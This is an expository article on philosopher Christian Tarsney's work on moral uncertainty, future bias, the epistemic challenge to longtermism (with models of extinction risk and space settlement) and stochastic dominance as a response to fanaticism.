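# Christian Tarsney on the epistemic challenge to longtermism and AI power-seeking

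## Tarsney's career and the ideas his work relies on

Christian Tarsney is a philosopher at the University of Toronto who works on ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Most of his papers are about how to act well when you are unsure what your choices will lead to or which moral principles are correct. His main subjects are whether anyone can predictably improve the far future and how much weight tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes deserve. More recently he has written about deception and power-seeking by AI systems.

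In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) defended "hedging", the view that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should sometimes weigh several theories against each other instead of acting on the most likely one. According to his curriculum vitae (Tarsney 2025), he then spent a postdoctoral year at Groningen, four years (2018 to 2022) at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how altruists can do the most good with their resources, and three years at the Population Wellbeing Initiative of the University of Texas at Austin. He moved to Toronto as an assistant professor in August 2025. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, funded much of his move into AI research. In September 2024 it gave him $278,562 for two years of research and professional development in the philosophy of AI,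 and a month later it gave $885,000 to a project on AI agency and decision-making that he led with Brad Knox.

### Lotteries, value and the far future

In decision theory, an agent who chooses an option gets a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A rescue attempt that saves ten people with probability 0.3, and otherwise nobody, is a lottery, and so is a safer attempt that is certain to save two. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each life saved has a value of 1, the risky rescue has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the safe one has an expected value of 2. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore chooses the risky rescue, even though it will probably save nobody.

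The rule can also favour caution. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey by Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill, uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it, or with drug B or C. One of those two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If relief has a value of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90, so she ought to prescribe A even though she knows it is not the best drug. Under uncertainty, the option a person ought to choose may therefore not be the one most likely to be best.

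Utilitarians disagree about how to assign numbers to outcomes. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians rank them by welfare per person. For example, a world of ten people at welfare level 8 has a total of 80, and a world of thirty people at level 5 has a total of 150. The total view therefore favours the larger world, while the average view favours the smaller one.

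On the total view, the far future looks overwhelmingly important because so many people may live in it. Longtermism is the view that possible effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do, at least in most of our most important choices. It is a claim about what our actions can bring about as well as what matters, so it depends on whether we can predictably influence the far future.

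If we can, but only just, most of the expected value of trying might come from very small probabilities of very large and lasting effects. Whoever acts on it then comes close to fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however large, is worth giving up for a tiny probability of some vastly greater good. (The encyclopedia's definition adds that any sure harm, however large, is worth accepting to avoid a tiny probability of some vastly greater harm.) Tarsney gave an illustration in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*. You can guarantee that the universe will contain a trillion happy people over its whole history, or you can gamble. The gamble will almost certainly produce a trillion miserable people instead, but it has a one in 10^100 chance of creating any finite number of happy people you choose. If a happy life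 counts as 1 and a miserable one as −1, you can give the gamble the higher expected value by choosing a number above about 2 × 10^112.

The example requires a scale of value with no upper limit. Total welfare is one such scale, since there can always be more people. An expected-value maximizer who cares about average welfare, and thinks there is a limit to how good or bad a single life can be, is not a fanatic in this sense.

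### Uncertainty about morality itself

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are correct, rather than about facts. For example, someone might have a credence (degree of belief) of 0.9 that eating a certain meal with meat is permissible and 0.1 that it is gravely wrong. The strength of the reasons to choose an option is usually called its "choiceworthiness". If eating the meal has a choiceworthiness of 1 if permissible and −100 if gravely wrong, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1. Abstaining has a choiceworthiness of 0 either way, so she should abstain if she goes by expected choiceworthiness, but she may eat if she follows the theory she finds most likely.

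Externalists, among them Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, reject the whole calculation. They hold that a person ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever she believes about morality. One of Harman's reasons is that if moral beliefs made a difference, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill report that many in the debate find externalism implausible, since people must decide somehow and have only their uncertain beliefs to guide them.

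For those who agree that moral beliefs matter, the simplest rule is to act on the theory in which they have the most credence. This rule, called My Favorite Theory, seems reckless when the act is an atrocity according to a runner-up with 49% credence. It also depends on how finely one divides theories. A person who believes in some form of priority for the worse off may spread her credence over hundreds of versions with slightly different weights, and her favorite may then have less than 1% of it. My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible, avoids this second problem but is sensitive to how one divides options. It also makes much the same mistake as prescribing drug B, because it ignores how bad the bad case is. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness takes account of both the probability and the size of a possible wrong. It is the form of hedging with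 the most defenders, and the two difficulties Tarsney has worked on both apply to it.

**Comparing amounts of value between theories.** Calculating the figure of −9.1 required putting the 1 and the −100 on one scale, though they come from rival moral views. Suppose you are torn between utilitarianism, which requires killing one person to save five, and an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent. To hedge between them, you need to know how many lives saved, by utilitarian standards, matter as much as one killing does under the prohibition. It is hard to see why the answer would be seven rather than six or twelve.

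The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the proposed solutions into three families. The first relies on common ground between particular theories. The second is based on a single universal scale of choiceworthiness on which every theory's verdicts fall. The third uses statistical methods to rescale each theory's scores so that, for instance, the variance is the same for every theory. Tarsney's proposal belongs to the first family and is deliberately modest.

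Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, published in 2018, begins with a woman called Clara. She is certain that she should maximize value and certain that pleasure has value, but unsure whether beauty has any. One theory, to which she gives probability *p*, counts only pleasure, in units he calls hedons. The other also counts beauty, and he defines one "aestheton" as the amount of beauty that the second theory treats as equal to one hedon. For any option *O*, she can then calculate

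EV(*O*) = hedons(*O*) + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons(*O*).

With *p* = 0.6, an option that yields 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons scores 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18. It beats an option that yields 15 hedons and no aesthetons, even though the theory she thinks more likely ranks them the other way. The second theory already sets the value of aesthetons relative to hedons, and both theories give hedons the same value, so no additional exchange rate between the theories is needed.

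The argument relies on that agreement, and Tarsney specifies when it fails. If Clara accepted the pleasure-only theory because she believes in objective moral facts, but accepted the other only on the supposition that morality depends on what people happen to value, she would have no obvious reason to think that a hedon is worth the same on both.

Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough shared content a "comparability class", and not all such classes are consequentialist. For example, a man might accept absolute prohibitions and think that each applies whenever he is more than 50% confident that its conditions hold. He must decide whether to kill an attacker who threatens ten people. If he is 70% confident that the attacker is innocent and, independently, 60% confident that morality forbids killing innocent attackers, he is only 42% confident that the killing would violate a prohibition.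 He may therefore go ahead by his own standard, applying the rule he already had for factual doubt to moral doubt as well.

A rough comparison between moral theories can still settle many choices. Suppose someone splits their credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a view that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. The second view might give the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does, or the well off less. Tarsney suggests that where the theory itself leaves this open, its weight for the badly off should lie between one and two times the utilitarian weight. This person should then help the badly off if the well off would gain less than 1⅓ times as much, and help the well off if they would gain more than 1½ times as much. Only the cases between those ratios remain unsettled.

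None of this helps someone who is unsure whether Kant's or Mill's moral theory is true. Tarsney concedes that comparability classes "may turn out to be few, small, and far between", but he denies that the hard cases count against hedging in general. Even someone certain of which moral theory is true may find duties to country and to family impossible to compare, and no one concludes from this that investors should stop weighing risks against returns. He tentatively suggests that people hedge within each class and use something cruder, such as a best guess, between classes. This seems right as a reply to those who call all hedging impossible, but it leaves the most familiar moral disagreements to a best guess.

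Some moral theories only rank options, so they can't be combined with other theories by calculating an expected value, which requires numbers. Commonsense morality, for example, may hold that one wrong is worse than another without there being any fact about how much worse. MacAskill proposed treating moral theories as voters and weighting each theory's vote by one's credence in it. In his version of the Borda count, the score a theory gives an option is the number of options it ranks below that option minus the number it ranks above.

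Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this implicitly relies on measurements that a theory that only ranks options lacks, and that the result depends on how one counts options. To illustrate the second problem, suppose you have credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks A above B and 0.4 in one that ranks B above A, so A wins. Now suppose there is also an option C, which both theories rank below B, though the second ranks it above A. The weighted scores become 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C. Adding C has made B win, even though neither theory ranks C first. Tarsney prefers the McKelvey uncovered set, a rule based on head-to-head contests. It eliminates an option only if some rival beats it directly and also does at least as well against every other option. In the example, A beats both B and C by 0.6 to 0.4, so only A survives.

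That rule handles rankings but ignores the extra information in theories that measure value. Other theories allow infinite values, have several dimensions of value that cannot be traded off, or only divide acts into permitted and forbidden. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* (2021) compares three ways of combining theories with such different structures. "Structural enrichment" adds numbers to the theories that lack them, as the Borda count does. The added numbers are hard to justify, and they can give very bad results when combined with equal variance. Suppose there are a million options and ten ranking theories, all of which agree that only the first hundred options are serious. Nine of the theories also rank the rest in detail, while the tenth treats the rest as equally bad. If the theories' scores must have equal variance within that choice, the tenth theory will determine the winner even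 if the agent gives it only 1% credence. Tarsney notes that this objection is much weaker if the variance is fixed over all possible options, but then the variance may not exist. "Structural depletion" discards whatever the theories do not have in common, including real information about how wrong an act is.

Tarsney tentatively favours a third approach, multi-stage aggregation, as the "least bad". It first combines theories of similar structure using a rule that suits them, such as expected choiceworthiness for theories that measure how choiceworthy options are, and then combines the results. The later stages still have to enrich or deplete structure, so this approach postpones the problems of the other two without removing them.

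Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* gives another reason to use comparisons wherever they are available. He gave up the rule he had once defended because it can lead a person through a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory she has any credence in. He found the same defect in My Favorite Option, the Borda rule and the equal-variance method, all of which try to avoid real comparisons of value between theories.

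### Future bias

Tarsney also works on the philosophy of time as a side interest, particularly on future bias, the preference that pains be past and pleasures be future. In a case from Derek Parfit, you wake in hospital unable to remember whether you had a three-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a one-hour one later today. Most people hope they had the operation yesterday, though that means more pain in total, and it is hard to say why the date should matter. One explanation is that we disregard the past because we cannot affect it. To test this, Tarsney, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton ran the survey experiment in *Future bias in action* (2020). They recruited 1,462 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 743, after dropping those who left questions unanswered or failed a comprehension check. Participants imagined that aliens had given them about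 10,000 electric shocks. Some could choose to take one more shock, knowing that the aliens would send word of their choice back in time and, if they accepted, would have given them fewer shocks earlier (one fewer in some versions, 100 fewer in others). The rest could not choose and only reported which of the two histories they would prefer. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and higher scores mean more future bias, the average was 5.07 among those who could only state a preference and 4.25 among those who could choose. This suggests that people care more about their past pain when they can affect it, but that some of the bias remains. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tarsney said that this result undercut his earlier view that such cases hardly change our intuitions. He also doubted that our powerlessness over the past could justify the bias, even if it partly explains it, because a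 pain that is certain to come tomorrow is equally beyond our control and we still care about it.

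## Whether we can predictably improve the far future

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) gives several reasons to doubt that we can predictably improve the far future, as longtermism requires. Experts on politics and economics often forecast little better than chance, and their accuracy falls the further ahead they look. Societies may be chaotic, so that differences too small to measure today produce very large ones later. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead. If our ability to predict our influence shrinks faster than the stakes grow, what we ought to do may depend mainly on the near future.

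Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge and separates it from a "control challenge", the claim that we couldn't substantially improve the far future even if we knew the objective chance of every consequence of every action. He finds the control challenge hard to believe, because someone who knew all those chances could write a book of exact instructions for the world's most important people and institutions, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. We can't write that book because we don't know what the instructions should be.

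To isolate this problem, Tarsney grants longtermists three assumptions that many people reject: rational agents assign precise probabilities to whatever is relevant to their decisions, the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, and under uncertainty one should maximize expected value. But on empirical questions, he mostly picks numbers unfavorable to longtermism.

### Survival or public health

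Tarsney imagines a foundation choosing between two ways to spend $1 million. It could fund public health programmes in poor countries (*N*, for "neartermist") or research on pandemics that might end civilization (*L*, for "longtermist"). The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. If each life saved is worth 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life in full health), *N* buys about 10,000 QALYs. Tarsney calls this unit of value one "valon", so *L* has the higher expected value if it is worth more than one valon.

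*L* is a persistent-difference strategy, meaning that it tries to put the world into a better state that will last, when a worse state would otherwise have lasted. A new constitution achieves little in the long run if the next government abolishes it, or if the country would have adopted the same one twenty years later anyway. Preventing extinction looks more likely to make a lasting difference, because extinction tends to be permanent.

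Even so, later events can cancel the grant's effect. Suppose the grant saves humanity in the year 2500, but a war wipes everyone out in the year 50,000. After that, it makes no difference that humanity survived 2500. Tarsney calls the war a negative "exogenous nullifying event", or ENE. A positive ENE cancels the effect by creating a civilization where there was none. For example, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after our extinction, or aliens might settle the region we left empty. "Exogenous" means only that the foundation's choice does not change the probability of these events.

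If ENEs occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). If one occurs every 10,000 years on average (*r* = 10⁻⁴), the grant has a 37% chance of still making a difference after 10,000 years but only a 0.005% chance after 100,000.

### If humanity settles the stars

Working against this decay is the possibility of growth. In Tarsney's "cubic growth model", humanity spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The expected value of the pandemic grant is

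EV(L) = p × ∫ (ve + vs·n((t − tl)s)) e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to tf.

The bracketed term is the value of having a civilization at time *t*, the exponential is the probability that no ENE has occurred by then, and *p* is how much the grant raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Time *t* is measured from the end of that period, in the year 3022.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
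|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the probability of surviving to 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ve | Value of civilization on Earth | 6 × 10⁵ valons a year |
| vs | Value per settled star | 3 × 10⁴ valons a year |
| n(x) | Stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| s | Speed of settlement | 0.1 of the speed of light |
| tl | Start of settlement | 0 (the year 3022) |
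| tf | When the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | ENEs per year | varies |

To estimate *p*, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point by devoting all its labour to the task for a thousand years. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours. The grant buys about 20,000 of those hours, or 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total, and multiplying that by one percent gives a *p* of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this figure far too pessimistic, since early spending on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the average dollar. Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point implies a *p* of at least 10⁻⁷, five million times larger.

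The figure for *vs* assumes that an average star supports 300 million people with lives comparable to happy lives today. Tarsney calls this the "Space Opera" scenario. In his "Dyson Spheres" scenario, settlers surround each star with computers that run simulated minds, and *vs* rises to 10²⁰.

One can find the break-even value of *r* by hand. Settlers need 1.3 million years to reach the edge of the Milky Way, and near the break-even point almost all the expected value arrives before then. After *t* years they have travelled 0.1*t* light years and can reach (4/3)π × (0.1*t*)³ × 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars, or about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ *t*³. At 3 × 10⁴ valons per star, that makes 2.76 × 10⁻³ *t*³ valons a year. The integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴, so

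EV(L) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 2.76 × 10⁻³ × 6/r⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴.

This exceeds one valon when *r* is below about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one ENE every 7,400 years. (Earth adds less than a thousandth of a valon at that rate.) Because of the fourth power, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the grant 10,000 times more valuable, at least until settlement has spread through the whole Milky Way. The table gives some of Tarsney's results, with those of his Earthbound "steady state" model for comparison.

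| r (ENEs per year) | EV(L) with space settlement | Time by which 99% of that value arrives | EV(L) if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.00000123 | 542 years | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000344 | 9,997 years | 0.000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.32 | 100,451 years | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,200 | 1 million years | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.74 × 10⁷ | 5.6 million years | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.49 × 10¹¹ | 1 billion years | 1.19 |

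Tarsney does not estimate *r*, but he is fairly confident that it is below 10⁻². He sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that they have little effect before the stars burn out.

### Will the danger pass?

Many longtermists think that the risk of extinction is high today, which makes reducing it seem urgent. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk also makes survival less valuable, because a civilization that escapes one disaster will probably soon meet another. If every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only a tenth of a century, whatever the level of risk. If the value of each century instead grows cubically, the same reduction is worth about 60 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 75 million times when it is 0.2%.

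If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, *r* in Tarsney's model would be about 0.0022. The pandemic grant would then be worth about a fifth of a QALY, compared with 10,000 for public health.

Longtermists who accept such estimates therefore need humanity to be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends soon and leaves humanity much safer. In a model without growth, Thorstad calculates that removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% per century, but only three centuries if the danger lasts twenty. He finds the arguments for a short time of perils weak. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser are vague. An economic model in which richer societies buy more safety treats consumption as the source of danger, but the worst risks come from technology. Colonies on Mars would not obviously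 stop an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

Tarsney shares some of this doubt, which is partly why he assumes a constant *r*. People a century ago could not have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so new ones may replace them. But his model starts in 3022, which leaves a thousand years for the risk to fall. A 20% risk in each of those ten centuries would leave an 11% chance of getting to 3022, a much smaller problem for longtermism than the same risk continuing forever. Thorstad accepts that our descendants might be safer once they have spread across many star systems, though he thinks this will take many millennia.

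The constant risk may also be lower than Thorstad's pessimists believe. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of his work, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Tarsney's break-even point lies between the two estimates. The grant is worth 0.0003 valons on Stern's estimate and at least 3.3 on Ng's. Someone who finds them equally credible should average these expected values rather than the rates. The average is about 1.7 valons, so the grant beats public health.

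### If humanity stays on Earth

In the steady state model there is no growth term. Humanity stays in the solar system, produces the same value every year, and lasts at most 500 million years, until the brightening Sun may make Earth uninhabitable:

EV(L) = p × ve × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to 5 × 10⁸ years.

Since *p* × *ve* is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ valons a year, the grant is worth roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/*r*, and it beats public health only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. ENEs would then have to occur less than once every 83 million years on average. New intelligent species might well evolve more often than that, so this looks like a bad result for longtermism.

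Much of the trouble, however, comes from the tiny value of *p*. Tarsney notes that if *p* were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today, the break-even rate would rise to 0.006 a year. Todd's figure for *p* would put it at 0.06 with no other change. That is about one civilization-ending event every 17 years, which few people expect. The case for longtermism is harder to make without space settlement, but someone who thinks that money can reduce extinction risk fairly cheaply may not need to assume it.

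### What small credences do

So far each calculation has used a single value for each quantity, and Tarsney thinks this is the wrong way to decide. We are very unsure about *r*, and about whether humanity will settle space, and an expected value should reflect that. He avoids inventing a full probability distribution for each quantity, because the answer would depend on guesses about its extremes. Instead he sets minimum credences that he thinks it would be overconfident to go below. He gives space settlement a probability of at least one in a thousand. If it happens, he gives at least one in a thousand to *r* being 10⁻⁶ or lower. With the other values as before, these two credences alone guarantee that the grant is worth at least

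10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 4.74 × 10⁷ = 47.4 valons.

Here Tarsney puts all the remaining probability on the Earthbound model with *r* = 10⁻³, where the grant is nearly worthless, and the grant still comes out ahead. A one-in-a-million credence in Dyson spheres, given settlement, would also put it ahead, even without a low *r*, and yields about 1,110 valons. A one-in-a-hundred credence in settlement at 80% of the speed of light is not enough on its own. Combining all these credences gives 1.6 × 10¹¹ valons.

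An anonymous reviewer of the paper replied that the probability of Dyson spheres, or of such fast travel, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident, since both seem technologically feasible and future people would have understandable reasons to want them. The reviewer's figure also doesn't affect the 47.4 valons, because that calculation assumes neither. To avoid that result, one would have to believe that the chance of humanity both settling space and becoming very stable is less than about one in 47 million. Thorstad's criticisms show that stability is far from assured, but they hardly justify being that confident that it won't happen. They do make it more likely that the grant's advantage depends on remote possibilities, and whether it is reasonable to act on those is a separate question.

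The model also matters for choosing among longtermist projects. Reforms of institutions or values probably face a higher *r* than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. Tarsney suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. When *r* is 10⁻⁵, nearly all the value arrives within one or two million years. People who expect civilization to become extremely stable would have reason to consider longer periods.

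### Doubts about the direction of our influence

The minimum credences help only if the grant does more good than harm in expectation. Tarsney acknowledges that it may not, because the future may not be good. Civilizations might drift between good and terrible political systems, and the expected value of ensuring they exist would then be close to zero. He answers that the good and the bad would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. This seems right, but the expected value could still be negative. The far future would then still dominate the decision, and the foundation should not fund the pandemic research for the far future's sake.

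A related worry is that Tarsney assumes precise probabilities. On a rival view, someone with poor evidence should have a set of probability functions, and so a set of credences in a given claim instead of one (Lewis 2023, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*). Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this view with the "maximality rule", which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. He argues that many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend on these terms. If every function in the foundation's set met Tarsney's minimum credences and made *p* at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the pandemic grant would still have the higher expected value on all of them. But if the research were slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one on even one function, *p* would be negative on that function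 and the rule would permit either grant. Tarsney leaves open how to handle imprecise probabilities, which he expects to make longtermism harder to defend, and how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that we should give no weight to effects a billion or more years away. One of his arguments is that we cannot tell which acts would help. He imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into reducing extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century. Over 10,000 years, the war would raise humanity's chance of survival from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses the example to show that such stories are easy to invent and hard to rank, not to recommend the war. This is a serious objection to any confident estimate of *p*, although it is less persuasive for disease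 surveillance than for schemes that depend on centuries of politics.

Schwitzgebel also argues that our influence becomes negligible even if we can guess its direction. If the causal chain from an act to its distant benefit has a 50% chance of breaking every century, the probability that it lasts a billion years is less than one in a number with a million zeros. Even with a 1% chance of breaking every million years, which he considers a generous assumption, it has only a 0.004% chance of lasting that long. But that rate is equivalent to *r* = 10⁻⁸, at which Tarsney's cubic growth model makes the grant worth 4.49 × 10¹¹ valons. About 1% of this, more than four billion valons, arrives after the first billion years. The gains from space settlement can therefore outweigh a very high chance that the chain breaks, and Schwitzgebel's argument works only if he is nearly certain that it breaks much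 faster. His conclusion also matters less to longtermists than it may seem, because most of their case could rest on the first few million years.

Schwitzgebel also argues that if there is any chance the universe lasts forever, each of our acts may have infinitely many good and bad effects, and its expected value is then undefined. Tarsney's model excludes this possibility by ending when the last stars burn out. He and Hayden Wilkinson address the problem in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2025). According to *Eternal futures and finite agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that agents can still act meaningfully by influencing finite parts of an infinite world. Schwitzgebel doubts that their method covers every case.

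### How much longtermism would ask of us

Even if reducing extinction risk beats the best near-term alternatives, it does not follow that the far future should govern everything we do. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only a "minimal" view, on which philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct much more effort towards risks from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The "expansive" view holds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that the far future determines which option is best in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world GDP already went to longtermist projects. Greaves and Tarsney consider the arguments for the expansive view much more speculative.

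Greaves and Tarsney do find some promising projects besides reducing these risks directly. Better health systems and forecasting would reduce them indirectly. Philanthropists could also invest money for altruists in later centuries, or promote space settlement. Greaves and Tarsney are less impressed by faster economic growth, which may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. They are very uncertain about attempts to improve values and institutions permanently, since many people already compete to shape them and it is unclear what would make any success last.

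For everyday decisions, they consider a "many levers" argument. A nutritious breakfast makes you slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which probably makes some difference to the long-term future. If the stakes are astronomical, this effect might outweigh the taste of the breakfast. They call the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how much such indirect effects shrink along the way. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, agrees that a philanthropist free to support any cause "could do far worse than funding a longtermist cause", but thinks longtermism applies to far fewer decisions beyond that.

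How much money longtermism would require depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out. Greaves and Tarsney consider a case where the world spends 0.001% of its GDP on reducing existential risk. Both this spending and ordinary consumption have logarithmic returns, so doubling the money always adds the same benefit. The ideal share is about 0.25% of GDP if an extra dollar on risk reduction does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much. Longtermists disagree by at least this much. In the cubic growth model, lowering *r* from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raises the value of the pandemic grant from about 3 to 33,000 times that of public health, and no one can yet say which rate is closer to the truth.

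## How much weight tiny probabilities deserve

Tarsney's pandemic grant can have a higher expected value than public health spending because of a small chance that humanity will settle space and become very stable. The grant itself also has only a tiny chance of making any difference, so Tarsney worries that its whole advantage could depend on a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Spending the same $1 million on public health would save about 333 lives, and many people who normally trust expected value would hesitate to give those up for such odds.

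He suggests a test of how far a choice depends on remote possibilities. You list each option's outcomes from worst to best, cut off the worst ones up to some total probability and the best ones up to the same probability, and recalculate the expected values. The smaller the cut that changes the ranking, the more the choice depends on extreme outcomes. If the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and a 2% chance of 100, the gamble has an expected value of 2, but cutting about 1% from each end brings it down to 1. For the pandemic grant, a far smaller cut might be enough. Tarsney's more favourable estimate is 10⁻⁸ or more. It assumes that the grant has a 10⁻⁷ chance of preventing extinction, and that space settlement, fast travel, enormous value per star and a very low rate of nullifying events are each more likely than not.

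Tarsney treats the test as a rough guide. A choice between two nearly tied options will also seem to depend on extremes, because the slightest cut reverses their order. The test doesn't determine how small a cut should make us stop trusting expected value, so he uses stochastic dominance for that.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching at least one level. Imagine two tickets for a fair coin toss, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2. The second therefore dominates, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads. Hardly any decision theorist thinks it rational to choose a dominated option.

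Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, later revised as *Expected Value, to a Point*, proposes that rationality under uncertainty requires only avoiding dominated options. This looks far too permissive, because it seems to let you choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, since the first gives a slightly better chance of saving anyone. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world do not know how much value it contains apart from what their choice affects, such as the welfare of past people, past animals and distant aliens. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other when it did not before.

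Suppose the choice is again between a sure gain of 1 and a 2% chance of 100, and that background value follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that falls by the same proportion with each step away from its central peak. Its scale, *b*, measures how spread out it is. For any target for total value at or below the peak, the sure gain multiplies the probability of missing the target by e^(−1/*b*). The gamble multiplies that probability by 0.98 + 0.02e^(−100/*b*), because the gamble adds nothing 98% of the time and 100 otherwise.

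| Scale of background value | Sure gain reduces the probability of missing by | Gamble reduces it by | Does the gamble dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10 | 9.5% | 2.0% | No |
| b = 1000 | 0.10% | 0.19% | Yes |

When *b* is 1000, the gamble also gives a better chance of reaching any target above the centre, so it dominates. When *b* is 10, neither option dominates. The sure gain is better for low targets, but the gamble gives about a 1% chance of reaching a total of 100, against 0.003% for the sure gain. The gamble starts to dominate when *b* reaches about 62.

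A gamble cannot reduce the probability of missing a low target by more than its probability of success. So with *b* = 1000, a gamble with less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success cannot dominate a sure gain of 1, however large the prize.

Tarsney proves general versions of both results. An option with a higher expected value than another will dominate it once the background is spread out enough, provided the background distribution has the right kind of tails. But if you hold the background fixed and keep making a prize larger and proportionately less likely, the option offering that prize eventually stops dominating, even though its expected value stays the same.

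In ordinary choices, the rule nearly matches expected value. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving the two is above 25%. If the background value follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% probability of lying within 500 lives of its centre, the act dominates doing nothing once that chance is above about 25.2%.

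### The assumption about the tails

Tarsney's first result requires the tails of a distribution, its extreme high and low ends, to be "exponential or heavier", meaning there is a limit to how fast the curve falls relative to its height. A Laplace distribution only just qualifies, while a normal distribution doesn't because its relative rate of fall keeps increasing without limit further out.

The tails can matter even where they contain almost no probability. If background value were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1000, the gamble would give a better chance than the sure gain of reaching any target down to about 16 standard deviations below the average. The sure gain does better for targets below that, so the gamble does not dominate, even though the probability of a total that low is less than 10⁻⁵⁰. This is awkward for a theory that is supposed to keep minuscule probabilities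 from deciding our choices, since no evidence could settle the shape of the curve so far out. A partial reply is that someone who is also unsure how spread out the background value is should average over many normal curves, and the average can have much heavier tails. One natural way of averaging them gives exactly a Laplace distribution.

Another assumption is that background value is independent of the value the chosen option produces. The two may be linked if they depend on the same unknown. For instance, if fish can suffer more than we think, both the background total and the value of a programme to help fish would change.

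It may also seem odd that the welfare of distant aliens could affect whether you have to accept a gamble on Earth. You could avoid this by considering only the difference your choice makes, but then you would sometimes choose a dominated option.

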